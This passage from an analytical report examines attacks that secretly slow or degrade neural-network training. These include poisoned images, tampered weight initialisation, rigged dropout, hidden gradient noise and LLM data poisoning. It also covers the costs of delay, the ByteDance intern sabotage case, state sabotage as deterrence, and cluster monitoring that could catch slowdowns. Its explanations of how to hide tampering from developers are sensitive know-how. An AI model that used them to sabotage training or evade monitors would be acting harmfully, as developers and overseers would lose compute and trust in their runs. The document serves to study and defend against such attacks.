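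On a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the slow-down factor depended heavily on the target accuracy. A ResNet trained on clean data reached 94% in 23 epochs, and its best accuracy was 94.36%. With 18% of the images strongly altered, reaching 94% took 247 epochs, nearly 11 times as long. For targets of 91% to 93%, the same poison changed the training time by between −5% and +21%. A tiny loss of accuracy can cause a very long delay when the target is just below the best accuracy a model can reach.

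Part of the delay may come from having less useful data rather than from ambiguity. If the model learned nothing from the altered images, each epoch would contain only 82% as much useful data, and training would take about 22% more epochs (1/0.82 = 1.22), which is close to the increases Chen and Li report. They didn't test images with random noise of the same size, or a dataset with the same share of images missing. Either test would have shown how much the careful alteration adds to the delay.

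The attack also takes a lot of computation. Altering 9,000 images takes up to 1.8 million gradient calculations, the same number as 36 epochs over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the attacker must also train the surrogate. No run in the table lost more than 32 epochs. The attack might waste more computation than it uses only if many victims trained on the same poisoned dataset.

The attacker also needs to control a large part of the data. Delays were fairly consistent when the attacker controlled 10% to 18% of it, but according to Rahaman and colleagues, real attackers typically control less than 0.1% of open data sources. The attack is most plausible when a victim downloads an entire small dataset from a source the attacker runs.

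### Early stopping gives erratic results

In the second set of tests, the victim used early stopping, which ended training after 40 to 60 epochs without improvement. ResNet-50 trained for 7%, 15% and 28% more epochs as the altered share of CIFAR-10 rose from 2% to 10% to 18%. But when Chen and Li used the mild alteration on VGG-13, the number of epochs changed by +5%, +38% and −10%.

Chance has a large effect on when training stops under this rule, because one small improvement late in a run restarts the count and can add dozens of epochs, whether or not the data are poisoned. Chen and Li also used different minimum improvements and waiting periods in different experiments, and concede that they could hardly find one combination that worked everywhere. A real victim would choose these settings independently of the attacker, so these runs are weaker evidence than those with a fixed target.

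### Starting weights that silence neurons

An attacker who can alter the training software doesn't need to know anything about the data. In *Adversarial Initialization*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues describe a tampered software library that interferes once, when it sets the network's starting weights. They name longer training and lower accuracy as possible goals, and present the attack as a way for a company to "harm or delay" a competing product.

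The library draws random weights in the normal way and then rearranges them. Their average, their spread and the values themselves stay the same, so the usual summary statistics look normal. The attack exploits the activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two consecutive layers calculate

y = ReLU(B · ReLU(A·x + a) + b)

where x is the input, A and B are the layers' weights, and a and b are constants called biases.

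Suppose each layer has two neurons and no biases, and the input is (1, 1). In A, the attacker gives the first neuron the negative weights −0.5 and −0.3, and the second the positive weights 0.3 and 0.5. The neurons produce −0.8 and 0.8, which ReLU turns into 0 and 0.8. In B, the attacker uses positive weights to multiply the 0 and negative weights to multiply the 0.8. With the rows (0.5, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.5), the results are −0.24 and −0.40, and ReLU turns both into 0. The same happens for any positive input. A neuron that always outputs zero has a zero gradient, so training can't repair it.

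This arrangement almost never occurs by chance. If A has 100 weights and the attacker sorts them into a smaller half and a larger half, the probability of that split occurring at random is about 1 in 10²⁹.

Silencing every neuron would stop training and alert the developer, so the attacker needs a milder attack. In the first of two milder versions, the attacker sorts the weights into unequal groups, which leaves some neurons a chance of staying active. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, a later version of the work, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) trained 50 networks with different random starts for each setting on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. When the group of small weights made up 20% of the total, most networks reached normal accuracy but took longer on average. At 25%, some networks never learned, and above 30%, none learned.

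The attack can delay learning without damaging the model, at least in small networks, but only within a narrow range of settings. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a network either fails completely or recovers, because even a few working connections let training correct the rest.

In the first version of the paper, Grosse and colleagues report that training took 2 to 10 times as long on their smaller datasets, which contain 690 credit applications and 4,601 emails. The network for the credit data had only seven neurons in each hidden layer, so a tenfold delay would add almost no computing time.

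The other version keeps a chosen number of neurons active, which limits how much the network can learn. With four or eight active neurons, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was around 50% instead of above 90%, and the networks took about 50 more epochs to reach their best result. With more than 12, accuracy was normal.

On CIFAR-10, the same method reduced LeNet's accuracy from 65% to about 50% at best. Most of the tampered networks reached their best accuracy at an earlier epoch than untampered ones, as a damaged network can stop improving early. By that measure, the attack made training faster, though the victim got a much worse model.

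### What developers would blame

A developer working on a new problem doesn't reliably know how long training should take or what accuracy to expect. So if the loss still falls, but more slowly or to a higher level than hoped, Grosse and colleagues expect the developer to conclude that the problem is hard. The company might then spend longer on development, release a worse product or abandon the project.

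A developer who decides that the network is too small may enlarge it until enough neurons work. The bigger network may reach the desired accuracy, but every later run will take longer than it should.

To check what developers would suspect, Grosse and colleagues read the answers to 115 questions about failing networks on two popular programming forums. The suggested cause was a bug in 32.2% of cases, the data in 31.3% and the design of the model in 30.4%. Only four answers could have exposed the attack, and three of those concerned networks that weren't learning at all or whose loss was growing wildly, symptoms this attack avoids.

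This is decent evidence that people rarely suspected starting weights at the time, but weaker evidence about professional teams. Forum users often have little experience, while a company that repeatedly trains similar models knows what a normal run looks like. Grosse and colleagues accept that the attack would be obvious on a well-known dataset.

Some untampered networks reached only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which more than 98% is easy to achieve. A victim could therefore blame a bad result on bad luck. But a developer who suspected the weights could find the attack by plotting them as an image, which would show clear blocks instead of random speckle. Shuffling the weights before training starts undoes the attack, because only their arrangement was changed.

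Simpler tampering can also slow training. When the library secretly reduced the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001, training took longer and accuracy fell. Grosse and colleagues rejected this attack because developers routinely experiment with the learning rate and would probably notice that changing it had no effect.

### Dropping the most useful neurons

Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, tamper with randomness throughout training instead of once at the start. Dropout is a common technique to stop a network from memorising its training data. At each step, it sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero, often half, and scales up the rest to compensate. The attacker controls only which outputs the layer drops. The number dropped and the scaling stay correct, so a check of the layer's output against dropout's rules would find nothing wrong.

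The strongest of the four variants always drops the largest values. If a layer produces 4, 1, 3 and 2, ordinary dropout at a rate of 50% removes two at random. The attack removes the 4 and the 3, and the layer doubles the remaining 1 and 2. Yuan and colleagues believe that the largest values carry most of the information that distinguishes the classes. The weights that produced the dropped values also get no update in that step, so the most informative part of the layer hardly learns.

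Training nearly stopped. Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.1% on MNIST, from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, all close to random guessing. The validation loss never decreased from one epoch to the next, so the slow-down factor for any useful target has no finite value. However, the longest run lasted only 20 epochs, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may drastically slow convergence rather than prevent it.

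Yuan and colleagues mention longer training and higher costs as possible aims of this variant, but they designed it because they were dissatisfied with a gentler attack. The gentler attack dropped the first half of every batch, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 12 epochs from 82.8% to 79.4%. They dismissed this drop as one the model could quickly recover from. It would still be a success for an attacker who only wants to delay training, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how many extra epochs the recovery takes.

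The strong variant also becomes milder when the victim uses less dropout. Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 recovered quickly at lower dropout rates, while on CIFAR-100 it recovered only when the layer dropped as little as 10% of its outputs. The victim chooses the rate, so the attacker can't rely on causing a moderate delay. The attack also requires a model that uses dropout, and many large language models are pretrained without it.

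### Noise near the end of a run

Rahaman and colleagues designed an attack that hides its effect instead of maximising it. Their software, AiSPY, poses as an add-on that makes training faster. It can read and change the gradients after the program calculates them and before the update uses them. Package signing wouldn't stop it, since a signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show what the code does. Its "convergence sabotage" is meant to make the finished model 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate than it should be, a loss the victim will blame on poor settings or bad luck.

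The add-on does nothing at first except record the size of the gradient, written ‖g‖. Gradients tend to shrink as a model converges. Once ‖g‖ falls below a chosen fraction of its earlier peak, the add-on starts adding random noise to every gradient:

g̃ = g + ε,  with spread σ = α · (1 − ‖g‖/‖g‖ₘₐₓ) · s(g)

Here g̃ is the gradient that the update uses, ε is the noise and s(g) is the natural spread of the gradient's components. The factor in brackets is close to 0 when the gradient is near its peak and approaches 1 as the model converges. The attacker sets the overall strength with α.

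Noise scaled to natural variation can still be much larger than that variation. Rahaman and colleagues used values of 50 and 100 for α, and in the eight settings where a shrinking gradient triggered the attack, the noise started at roughly 10 to 45 times the natural spread. The damage stayed small because the learning rate was already low by then, so even a very noisy gradient moved the weights only a little. The paper describes the noise as indistinguishable from normal variation. That may be true of the accuracy curve, but it is hardly true of the gradients.

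Rahaman and colleagues tested three image classifiers on three datasets, with three random starts for each combination. The attack began between 53% and 87% of the way through training.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% to 94.6% | 77.8% to 76.0% | 65.8% to 64.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% to 94.1% | 78.1% to 75.8% | 69.6% to 69.1% |
| VGG-16 | 91.8% to 89.2% | 70.8% to 68.0% | 67.2% to 65.7% |

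The losses ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points and averaged 1.4. Five of the nine combinations fell within the intended range of 1 to 3 points, and the other four lost less than a point. The tests on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, used only part of its validation set to fine-tune models that had already learned to classify ImageNet.

Rahaman and colleagues used different triggers and noise strengths for different models, although they say the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's model. VGG-16 on ImageNet needed another kind of trigger because its gradients grew during training. An attacker who couldn't tune these settings in advance might do less damage, or so much that it attracts attention. The paper also argues that deeper networks resist the noise better, but ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets, where its noise setting was twice as high.

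### Why a full budget can still mean permanent loss

AiSPY's noise doesn't lengthen a run with a fixed number of epochs, because each step takes about as long as usual. The victim pays for the whole run, but the last 13% to 47% of it improves the model less than it should. Training for longer under the same noise wouldn't recover the lost accuracy.

The one-weight model with the loss (θ − 3)² shows why. If random noise with a spread of 1 disturbs every gradient, the weight still moves towards 3 but then keeps jittering around it, and the average loss settles at about 0.028. Another thousand steps wouldn't lower that average, whereas without noise the loss would keep falling. The noise doesn't affect loss targets that the model reaches before the noise starts.

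This setback lasts only while the noise continues. In the toy model, the average loss falls from 0.028 to below 0.01 within three steps once the noise stops. Rahaman and colleagues call the damage irreversible because the remaining gradient is too weak to correct it, but they don't report a test of removing the add-on and continuing to train. A real network at a very low learning rate would recover more slowly than the toy model, and perhaps not fully.

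### The four attacks compared

| Attack | Access needed | Slow-down | Accuracy lost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Li | A copy of the training data and the power to replace 10% to 18% of it | Factor of about 1.1 to 1.4 on average for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | Usually under 1 point | ResNet-50 on 73,257 small images |
| Grosse and colleagues | The code that sets the starting weights | Factor of 2 to 10 on tiny datasets, about 50 extra epochs on Fashion-MNIST, sometimes faster training | From none to complete failure | LeNet on CIFAR-10 |
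| Yuan and colleagues, strongest variant | The code that performs dropout | Training nearly stops at a 50% dropout rate, and recovers at lower rates | 60 to 85 points | VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Code that can change gradients throughout the run | None for easy targets, no finite factor for targets above the plateau | 0.1 to 2.9 points | ResNet-50 and VGG-16, fine-tuned on part of ImageNet |

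Deeper access gave the attackers more power but no better control over the length of a delay. Slightly larger changes to the starting weights stopped the network from learning instead of slowing it, and the dropout attack depended on a rate that the victim sets. Only the altered images produced a moderate delay with nearly normal accuracy across several modern image classifiers, and they also required the attacker to change the most data.

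The comparison is rough because the four papers measure different things. Chen and Li count epochs to a target, Grosse and colleagues record the epoch of best accuracy, and the other two papers fix the number of epochs and measure accuracy at the end. Rerunning the attacks from those last two papers with milder settings, and counting epochs to a target, could show whether they can delay training without lowering final accuracy.

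### Tests on language models

All four attacks use small image classifiers. Later studies of language models come close to the same questions, though mostly with other aims.

The biggest obstacle to repeating Chen and Li's attack at scale is probably the share of the data that an attacker must alter. For *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, 10% of the training data is about 1.5 trillion tokens. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of samples needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the dataset. One of its tests used 250 samples, or about 420,000 tokens. A backdoor teaches the model one rare association that the rest of the data seldom contradicts, but a general slow-down has to interfere with what the model learns from the rest of the data. There is little reason to expect a few hundred samples to be enough for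 that.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines damage to general learning more directly. The researchers trained language models of four sizes on data that included gibberish or answers that switched into French, and compared them with clean models on clean text at several points during training. Their theory describes how poison affects the exponent of a scaling law. If poison lowers the exponent, the slow-down factor grows with the length of the run. For example, if a clean and a poisoned model start with the same loss, and the poison reduces the exponent of the reducible loss from 0.15 to 0.14, the factor would be about 1.6 after a thousandfold increase in compute and about 2.5 after a millionfold increase. A short test could then badly underestimate the delay in a long run.

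The closest counterpart to hostile starting weights is a safety measure. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) studies how to alter a finished language model to make it harder for others to fine-tune, for instance for harmful purposes. The method, SpecDef, scales up the largest singular values of some weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular values measure how much it stretches inputs in the directions it stretches most. Larger values tend to make training unstable unless the learning rate is lowered, which slows progress. According to the paper, the altered models performed as well as the originals. A malicious supplier of pretrained weights could in principle use the same method to slow a customer's fine-tuning, and ordinary tests of the model wouldn't reveal it.

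Decentralised training, where volunteers who don't know one another each run part of a model, is open to attacks similar to those through training code. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested more than 75 ways for dishonest participants to interfere with language-model training. Its checks scored above 90% on F1, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. The paper also argues that attackers who escape detection have a negligible effect on convergence. Whether that is reassuring depends on what counts as negligible, because a small rise in the final loss can mean a lot of wasted compute.

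*Hail to the Thief* (2025) comes closest to a deliberate delay. It studies decentralised reinforcement learning in which participants share the answers their models generate and all train on them. A hostile participant can submit extremely long answers, which take longer to process. This lengthens each training step, whereas Chen and Li's images increase the number of steps the model needs. The paper's two defences stopped up to 100% of its other attacks but not this one, because honest answers can also be long. Capping answer length limits the attack, but developers have to set the cap separately for each task, since a hard problem may need a long answer.

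## What a delay costs and who gains from it

The experiments on slowed training measure the delay in steps, epochs or seconds. For the developer, the delay means extra hours on expensive processors, a wait for other work that needs them, staff time spent looking for the cause, and sometimes a later release. The processor hours are the easiest to price, but an outside attacker probably cares more about the release date.

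### The bill for processor time

If a developer plans a run of D days on N GPUs, and an attack slows it by a factor of s, the extra processor time costs

extra cost = 24 × N × p × D × (s − 1)

where p is the price of one GPU for one hour. At an assumed $2 an hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $4.8 million a day. A 90-day run slowed by 20% needs 18 more days, which cost $86.4 million.

That is the cost for a developer who trains to a fixed target. A developer who stops after 90 days regardless of progress spends the planned $432 million and gets five-sixths of the planned learning (1/1.2). This wastes a sixth of the budget, or $72 million, though the developer's bills are no higher than expected.

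GPUs cost more than $2 an hour to rent in late 2026. For the H100, an older Nvidia model, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 on an index of transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the "implied" price in late November at $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

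Developers of the largest models seldom publish both the size of the cluster and the length of the run, but Meta reported using 16,384 H100s over 54 days for part of the training of Llama 3, its 2024 language model. The same figures appear in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a commentary about sabotage at ByteDance on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

| Run | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per day | Cost of a 20% slow-down |
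|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs, 90 days | $2.00 (assumed) | $4.8 million | $86.4 million |
| Same, H100 transactions | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $118.4 million |
| Same, H100 advertisements | $3.53 | $8.5 million | $152.5 million |
| Same, B200 | $9.52 | $22.8 million | $411.3 million |
| Same, B300 | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $468.7 million |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s, 54 days | $2.74 | $1.1 million | $11.6 million |

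The training runs in the Blackwell rows are much bigger than those in the H100 rows, because a newer GPU does more work in an hour. A developer moving the same run to B200s would need fewer of them, so the cost of a delay wouldn't rise nearly as much as it does in the table. Large customers also negotiate their own prices, but one who had to rent at short notice would pay the market price, which rose 4.7% for B200s in a single week. On 100,000 B200s, that rise would add about $18 million to the cost of 18 extra days.

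### Displaced work and staff time

A developer that owns its GPUs pays no extra rent when a run takes too long, but it loses the other work those GPUs would have done. In the 90-day example, it loses 43.2 million GPU-hours, about twice as many as Meta used in its 54 days. Adding the value of this work to the rental cost would count the same hours twice. The developer either rents more GPUs to keep its other projects on schedule or delays those projects. Delaying them can be more expensive, for example if they are experiments that the next model depends on.

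Staff time is a larger share of the cost of a delay in small projects. If 20 engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, spent two months looking for the fault, their time would cost about $670,000. That is less than 1% of the $86.4 million in the large example. But on 504 GPUs, the size of the cluster that trained Solar Open, 18 extra days at the H100 transaction price would cost about $600,000, which is less than the cost of the search.

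The GPU-hours and staff time lost to an attack don't rise together. A steady slow-down that nobody notices wastes GPU-hours but takes up no staff time. An attack that keeps crashing a job may occupy a whole team while wasting few GPU-hours, since the developer can restart from a recent checkpoint.

### What 18 days are worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises by about 0.7 points in 18 days. At the recent pace reported by Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's pretraining loss falls by about 0.008 in the same time.

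The delay would be negligible for many runs, as both numbers suggest, but not for all. The index follows the best model from any developer, and its record jumps when someone releases a better one. An 18-day delay may leave the record unchanged or determine which company holds it. The index also doesn't measure customers or revenue. If a new model would earn an extra $1 billion a year until a successor replaced it on a fixed date, releasing it 18 days late would lose the developer about $49 million.

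The conversion also assumes the release date depends on when the run finishes. If safety tests or product work would have taken those 18 days anyway, the developer might release on time. If the team can't start its next model until this one is ready, the delay may carry over to that model too.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, has asked a court for damages over disrupted training. In August 2024 it dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern on its commercialisation technology team. Rumours then spread on Chinese social media that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company at least ten million dollars.

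On 19 October ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's training. It called the reported losses "seriously exaggerated". The company also said the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models, according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024). The article's headline nonetheless presents $10 million in damages as fact.

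In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training, out of frustration over how the team shared its resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

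Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, noted that it was unusual to sue an intern, and for so much. According to TechNode, legal experts thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8 million yuan would pay for about 550,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 GPUs for 23 days. At the same rate, the rumoured loss of $10 million would equal 8,000 GPUs standing idle for 26 days.

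The court awarded much less. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) that Bloomberg saw a ruling ordering Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $69,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages.

凤凰网's later article, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), reports that the court rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. 虎嗅网 cites Tian himself as the source of this information. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

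### Delay or spoiled results

The parties disagree about what Tian did. In a podcast on 12 October 2026, he said he had used a program written with ChatGPT's help to stop or hang another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He denied touching anyone else's experiments. If his account is accurate, he caused only delay, because a stopped job produces no false results.

Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement giving a very different account. Five of them signed it. They allege that Tian interfered from March to July 2024, first with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and then with Goku, a much larger video-generation project.

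According to the colleagues' statement, Goku's training at first stopped every day or two and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Sudden jumps in the loss then made experiments meaningless. In the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts around the clock. The statement also alleges that Tian corrupted a component LlamaGen needed, and that its text-to-image model trained badly until the model's developer downloaded a clean copy of the component.

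ByteDance's allegation is closer to one of waste. In its notice, the company accused the intern of attacking a research project's training tasks and causing a "loss of resources", but it didn't claim that the attack had made a finished model worse.

| Account | Status | Period | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian, October 2026 | Partial admission | About ten days | One intern's jobs stopped or hung |
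| ByteDance, November 2024 | Allegation | June and July 2024 | Resources wasted on a research project |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | Allegation | March to July 2024 | Two projects interrupted, some results spoiled |
| Court, first ruling | Finding, under appeal | None in press reports | Breach of contract |

The ruling doesn't settle which version is right, since either a few stopped jobs or months of tampering could breach an intern's contract. The colleagues' account is more detailed and cites internal records. 凤凰网 checked three of the named witnesses and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. That is good evidence that they were there, but their own work suffered, so they may not be impartial.

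In 2024 TechNode reported that Tian had repeatedly denied involvement, but he now says he never denied what he did.

None of these accounts includes a slow-down factor or the number of GPU-hours lost. To calculate either, ByteDance would have to separate delay caused by the interference from accidental delay. Accidental delay wasted about a tenth of the GPU time in the company's language-model jobs that Lin and colleagues studied.

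### Why an insider might prefer delay

An insider competing for computing power can gain from a stalled job right away, because the stall may free GPUs. In the interview that 钛媒体's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares with the other accounts, Tian says he wanted to stop the other intern's programs to free GPUs for everyone else. He says that intern was taking more than a fair share and shutting down colleagues' jobs. He denies that he was ever short of GPUs himself.

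His former colleagues suggest a less generous motive, competition for GPUs. By their account, Goku and the image-generation project that Tian ran had roughly equal shares of GPUs when Goku began in April 2024. In June, managers started to favour Goku and gave it newly rented GPUs first. The alleged attacks moved to Goku over the same months. The timing fits a fight over GPUs but doesn't prove one, since Goku was also becoming the most important target for anyone with a grudge.

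The alleged interference seems to have failed as a way of winning GPUs. According to the statement, Goku received more GPUs and extra engineers to stabilise its training. Managers who believe in a project may respond to delays by giving it more resources.

An insider who wants a colleague's method to look bad gains more from spoiling the results than from delaying them. If a run finishes with a poor score, the team may decide the method doesn't work and drop it, but they can't judge the method from a crashed job. Delay is more useful to someone who wants the GPUs back, or who wants to finish first without leaving evidence in the results.

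### Why a rival might prefer delay

A rival company gains from a delay only if the delay changes which company finishes first. Slowing a competitor by 18 days is worth a lot to a company that is two weeks behind and little to one that is six months behind. The victim's costs are a poor guide to the attacker's gain, because the $86.4 million in the example doesn't go to the rival. Other competitors also gain the same amount of time without taking any legal risk.

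Slowing a rival's training run is a better choice than spoiling the model when the victim tests accuracy carefully but has no reliable idea of how long training should take. Most developers test a model before release, and a bad score may lead them to repeat the run, which causes a longer delay but also starts an investigation. If nobody noticed the damage, the attacker would often do better with a spoiled model, because the victim would release a weak product and learn its faults from customers. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a discouraged company might give up, which would be the best outcome for the attacker.

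A cloud provider that charges by the hour would have the simplest motive for slowing down a customer's training, because it would collect the extra fees. But it would also have the most to lose if customers found out, and it could legally raise its prices instead.

### Sabotage as deterrence between states

Governments might want a delay for strategic reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep states from racing to build AI far more capable than people. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

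According to this argument, a state would fear that a rival close to building such a system might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so the state would sabotage the project first. If every state expects this response, none gains by trying to build the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the major powers are already roughly in this position.

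*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly aggressive measures, starting with spying. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or data, or hackers quietly interfere with training, so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants follow, and then physical attacks on data centres. To prevent accidental escalation, the paper recommends that states make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

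The covert step in this proposal is mostly an attack that degrades the model's accuracy, but a state could have good reasons to slow training down instead. If it fears that a rival will lose control of a powerful system, secretly corrupting that system could make the danger worse. A delay gives the state time to catch up or negotiate without corrupting the model.

However, an attacker can gain only a limited amount of time this way. If a state made all of a rival's training 20% slower for a year, the rival would still complete ten months' worth of training. Delaying one 90-day run by a full year would require slowing it by a factor of about 5, which the victim would almost certainly notice.

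A hidden slow-down can delay a developer, but secrecy also prevents it from working as a deterrent, because a developer who blames bad luck for a slow run has no reason to think that a foreign government is warning it to stop. If the victim recognises the attack, it may be deterred, but it may also retaliate.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the research organisation RAND, points out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A state would have to judge how close its rival was to succeeding, and a wrong guess could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

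Jason Ross Arnold focuses on that guess in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that governments can't reliably see how far their rivals have got, so they could either miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spying to supply much of this information, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether the model in it is learning quickly or slowly. A state that had secretly slowed a rival's run would therefore need a source inside the project to find out whether the attack had worked.

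## Can the victim notice that training has been slowed?

The developer of a slowed run has logs that an outside attacker lacks, but the logs alone aren't always enough to detect the slowdown. Recorded step times show whether steps take longer than they used to. To detect that the model is learning less from each step, the developer also has to know how fast the loss should have been falling.

### Three measures of speed

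Throughput is the number of tokens or images that a run processes per second. It equals the batch size divided by the step time, so with a fixed batch size it gives the same information as the step time.

The share of peak computing speed puts throughput on an absolute scale. Engineers call it model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training a language model takes about six operations per weight per token, so

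MFU = (6 × weights × tokens per second) / (GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

Suppose a model with 10 billion weights processes 6.7 million tokens per second on 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 40%. If an attack made every step 10% longer from the beginning, the step time would be constant and look normal, but the MFU would be about 36%. The developer could recognize that as low only if they had a reason to expect 40%.

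Neither measure covers the hours when a run isn't training. For that, developers track the share of time spent on useful work, which excludes crashes, restarts and any steps the run has to repeat. Together with throughput it gives the length of a run:

run time = tokens needed / (tokens per second × share of time on useful work)

On the 504-GPU cluster that trained Solar Open, Lablup measured an average of 0.98 hours of lost time per failure, plus 33 minutes to reload the model. With those delays, a run that crashed every 16.7 hours would spend about 91% of its time on useful work. If it crashed every 6.6 hours, it would spend about 79% of its time on useful work and take 16% longer. An attacker who only stops jobs could therefore lengthen the run without changing the step times.

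### A cluster without step times

Lablup's operators could compare only whole sessions, not individual steps. They relied mainly on the error codes that Nvidia's driver records when a GPU fails. A machine that only slows down may produce no error code, for example when a fault reduces the speed of the link between a GPU and the rest of its machine.

When the operators suspected a machine, they often gave it a small job so that the scheduler couldn't pick it for the main run. The machine they excluded most was running such jobs the whole time it was out of training. This was a reasonable way to work without step times, but it depended on somebody remembering how fast earlier sessions had been. If a machine had been slow in every session, they would have had no faster session to compare with.

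Lablup recommends logging tokens per second in future, which takes only a simple settings change in the training software. The developer also needs a baseline from a run of the same size, because training can slow down at larger scale without any attack. When the Solar Open team moved from 16 machines to 60, throughput (presumably per GPU) fell by more than a fifth, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, and the team had to change how the software divided the work before throughput recovered. A storage bottleneck that had not shown up in tests on two to four machines also appeared at around 60.

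### What steadier timing makes visible

*Guard* describes a monitoring system that Amazon ran on a cluster with thousands of GPUs during several months of pretraining. The system looks for "grey nodes", machines that pass the usual health checks but run slowly under real work. One GPU at 77°C had cut its clock speed to 1.38 GHz, while cooler ones ran at 1.93 GHz. In another case, a network adapter failed, and the communication software quietly rerouted its traffic through a different GPU's adapter. The job continued, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4.

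The system collects temperatures, clock speeds, power use, network errors and transfer rates every 30 to 60 seconds, and compares each machine with the others in the same job. It flags a machine only when several readings stay abnormal for some time. The response then depends on the step time. If training hasn't slowed, the machine stays in the job under closer watch. If training is about 10% slower, the system waits for the next checkpoint before acting. If it is at least 20% slower, the system immediately restarts the job with a replacement machine.

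A machine that leaves the job must pass one to two hours of tests, alone and with other machines, before it can return. These tests matter because the flags are often wrong. In an evaluation with 1,000 healthy and 1,000 degraded samples, the system wrongly flagged 12.4% of the healthy ones and missed 7.8% of the degraded ones. At those rates, in a cluster of 1,000 machines with ten degraded, it would flag about nine of the ten and also about 123 healthy machines.

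With only standard health checks, the cluster's average MFU was 5% and failures came every 6.6 hours. With the full system, MFU was 17% and failures came every 16.7 hours. Average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%.

That last result determines how small an attack a developer could spot. *Guard* doesn't define the variation precisely, but suppose it is a standard deviation and the runs follow a normal distribution. With 20% variation, an attack that makes steps 10% longer slows a run by half a standard deviation, and about 31% of undisturbed runs would be at least that slow by chance. Timing more steps of the same run wouldn't help, because the variation is between runs. The developer would have to average about 16 attacked runs before the gap reached two standard errors. With 1% variation, a single run that is 10% slow would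 be ten standard deviations from the mean, and even the failed network adapter, which made steps 3.6% longer, would be noticeable.

The victim could notice the slowdown by comparing the run with earlier ones, at least on a cluster this steady, if an attack had not slowed those runs too. Comparing machines with one another would not help if all of them were equally slow.

### Recording every operation

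*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed monitor that Tencent has used for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The monitor records what the controlling program is doing and how long each phase of a step and each kernel takes. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs as part of a step.

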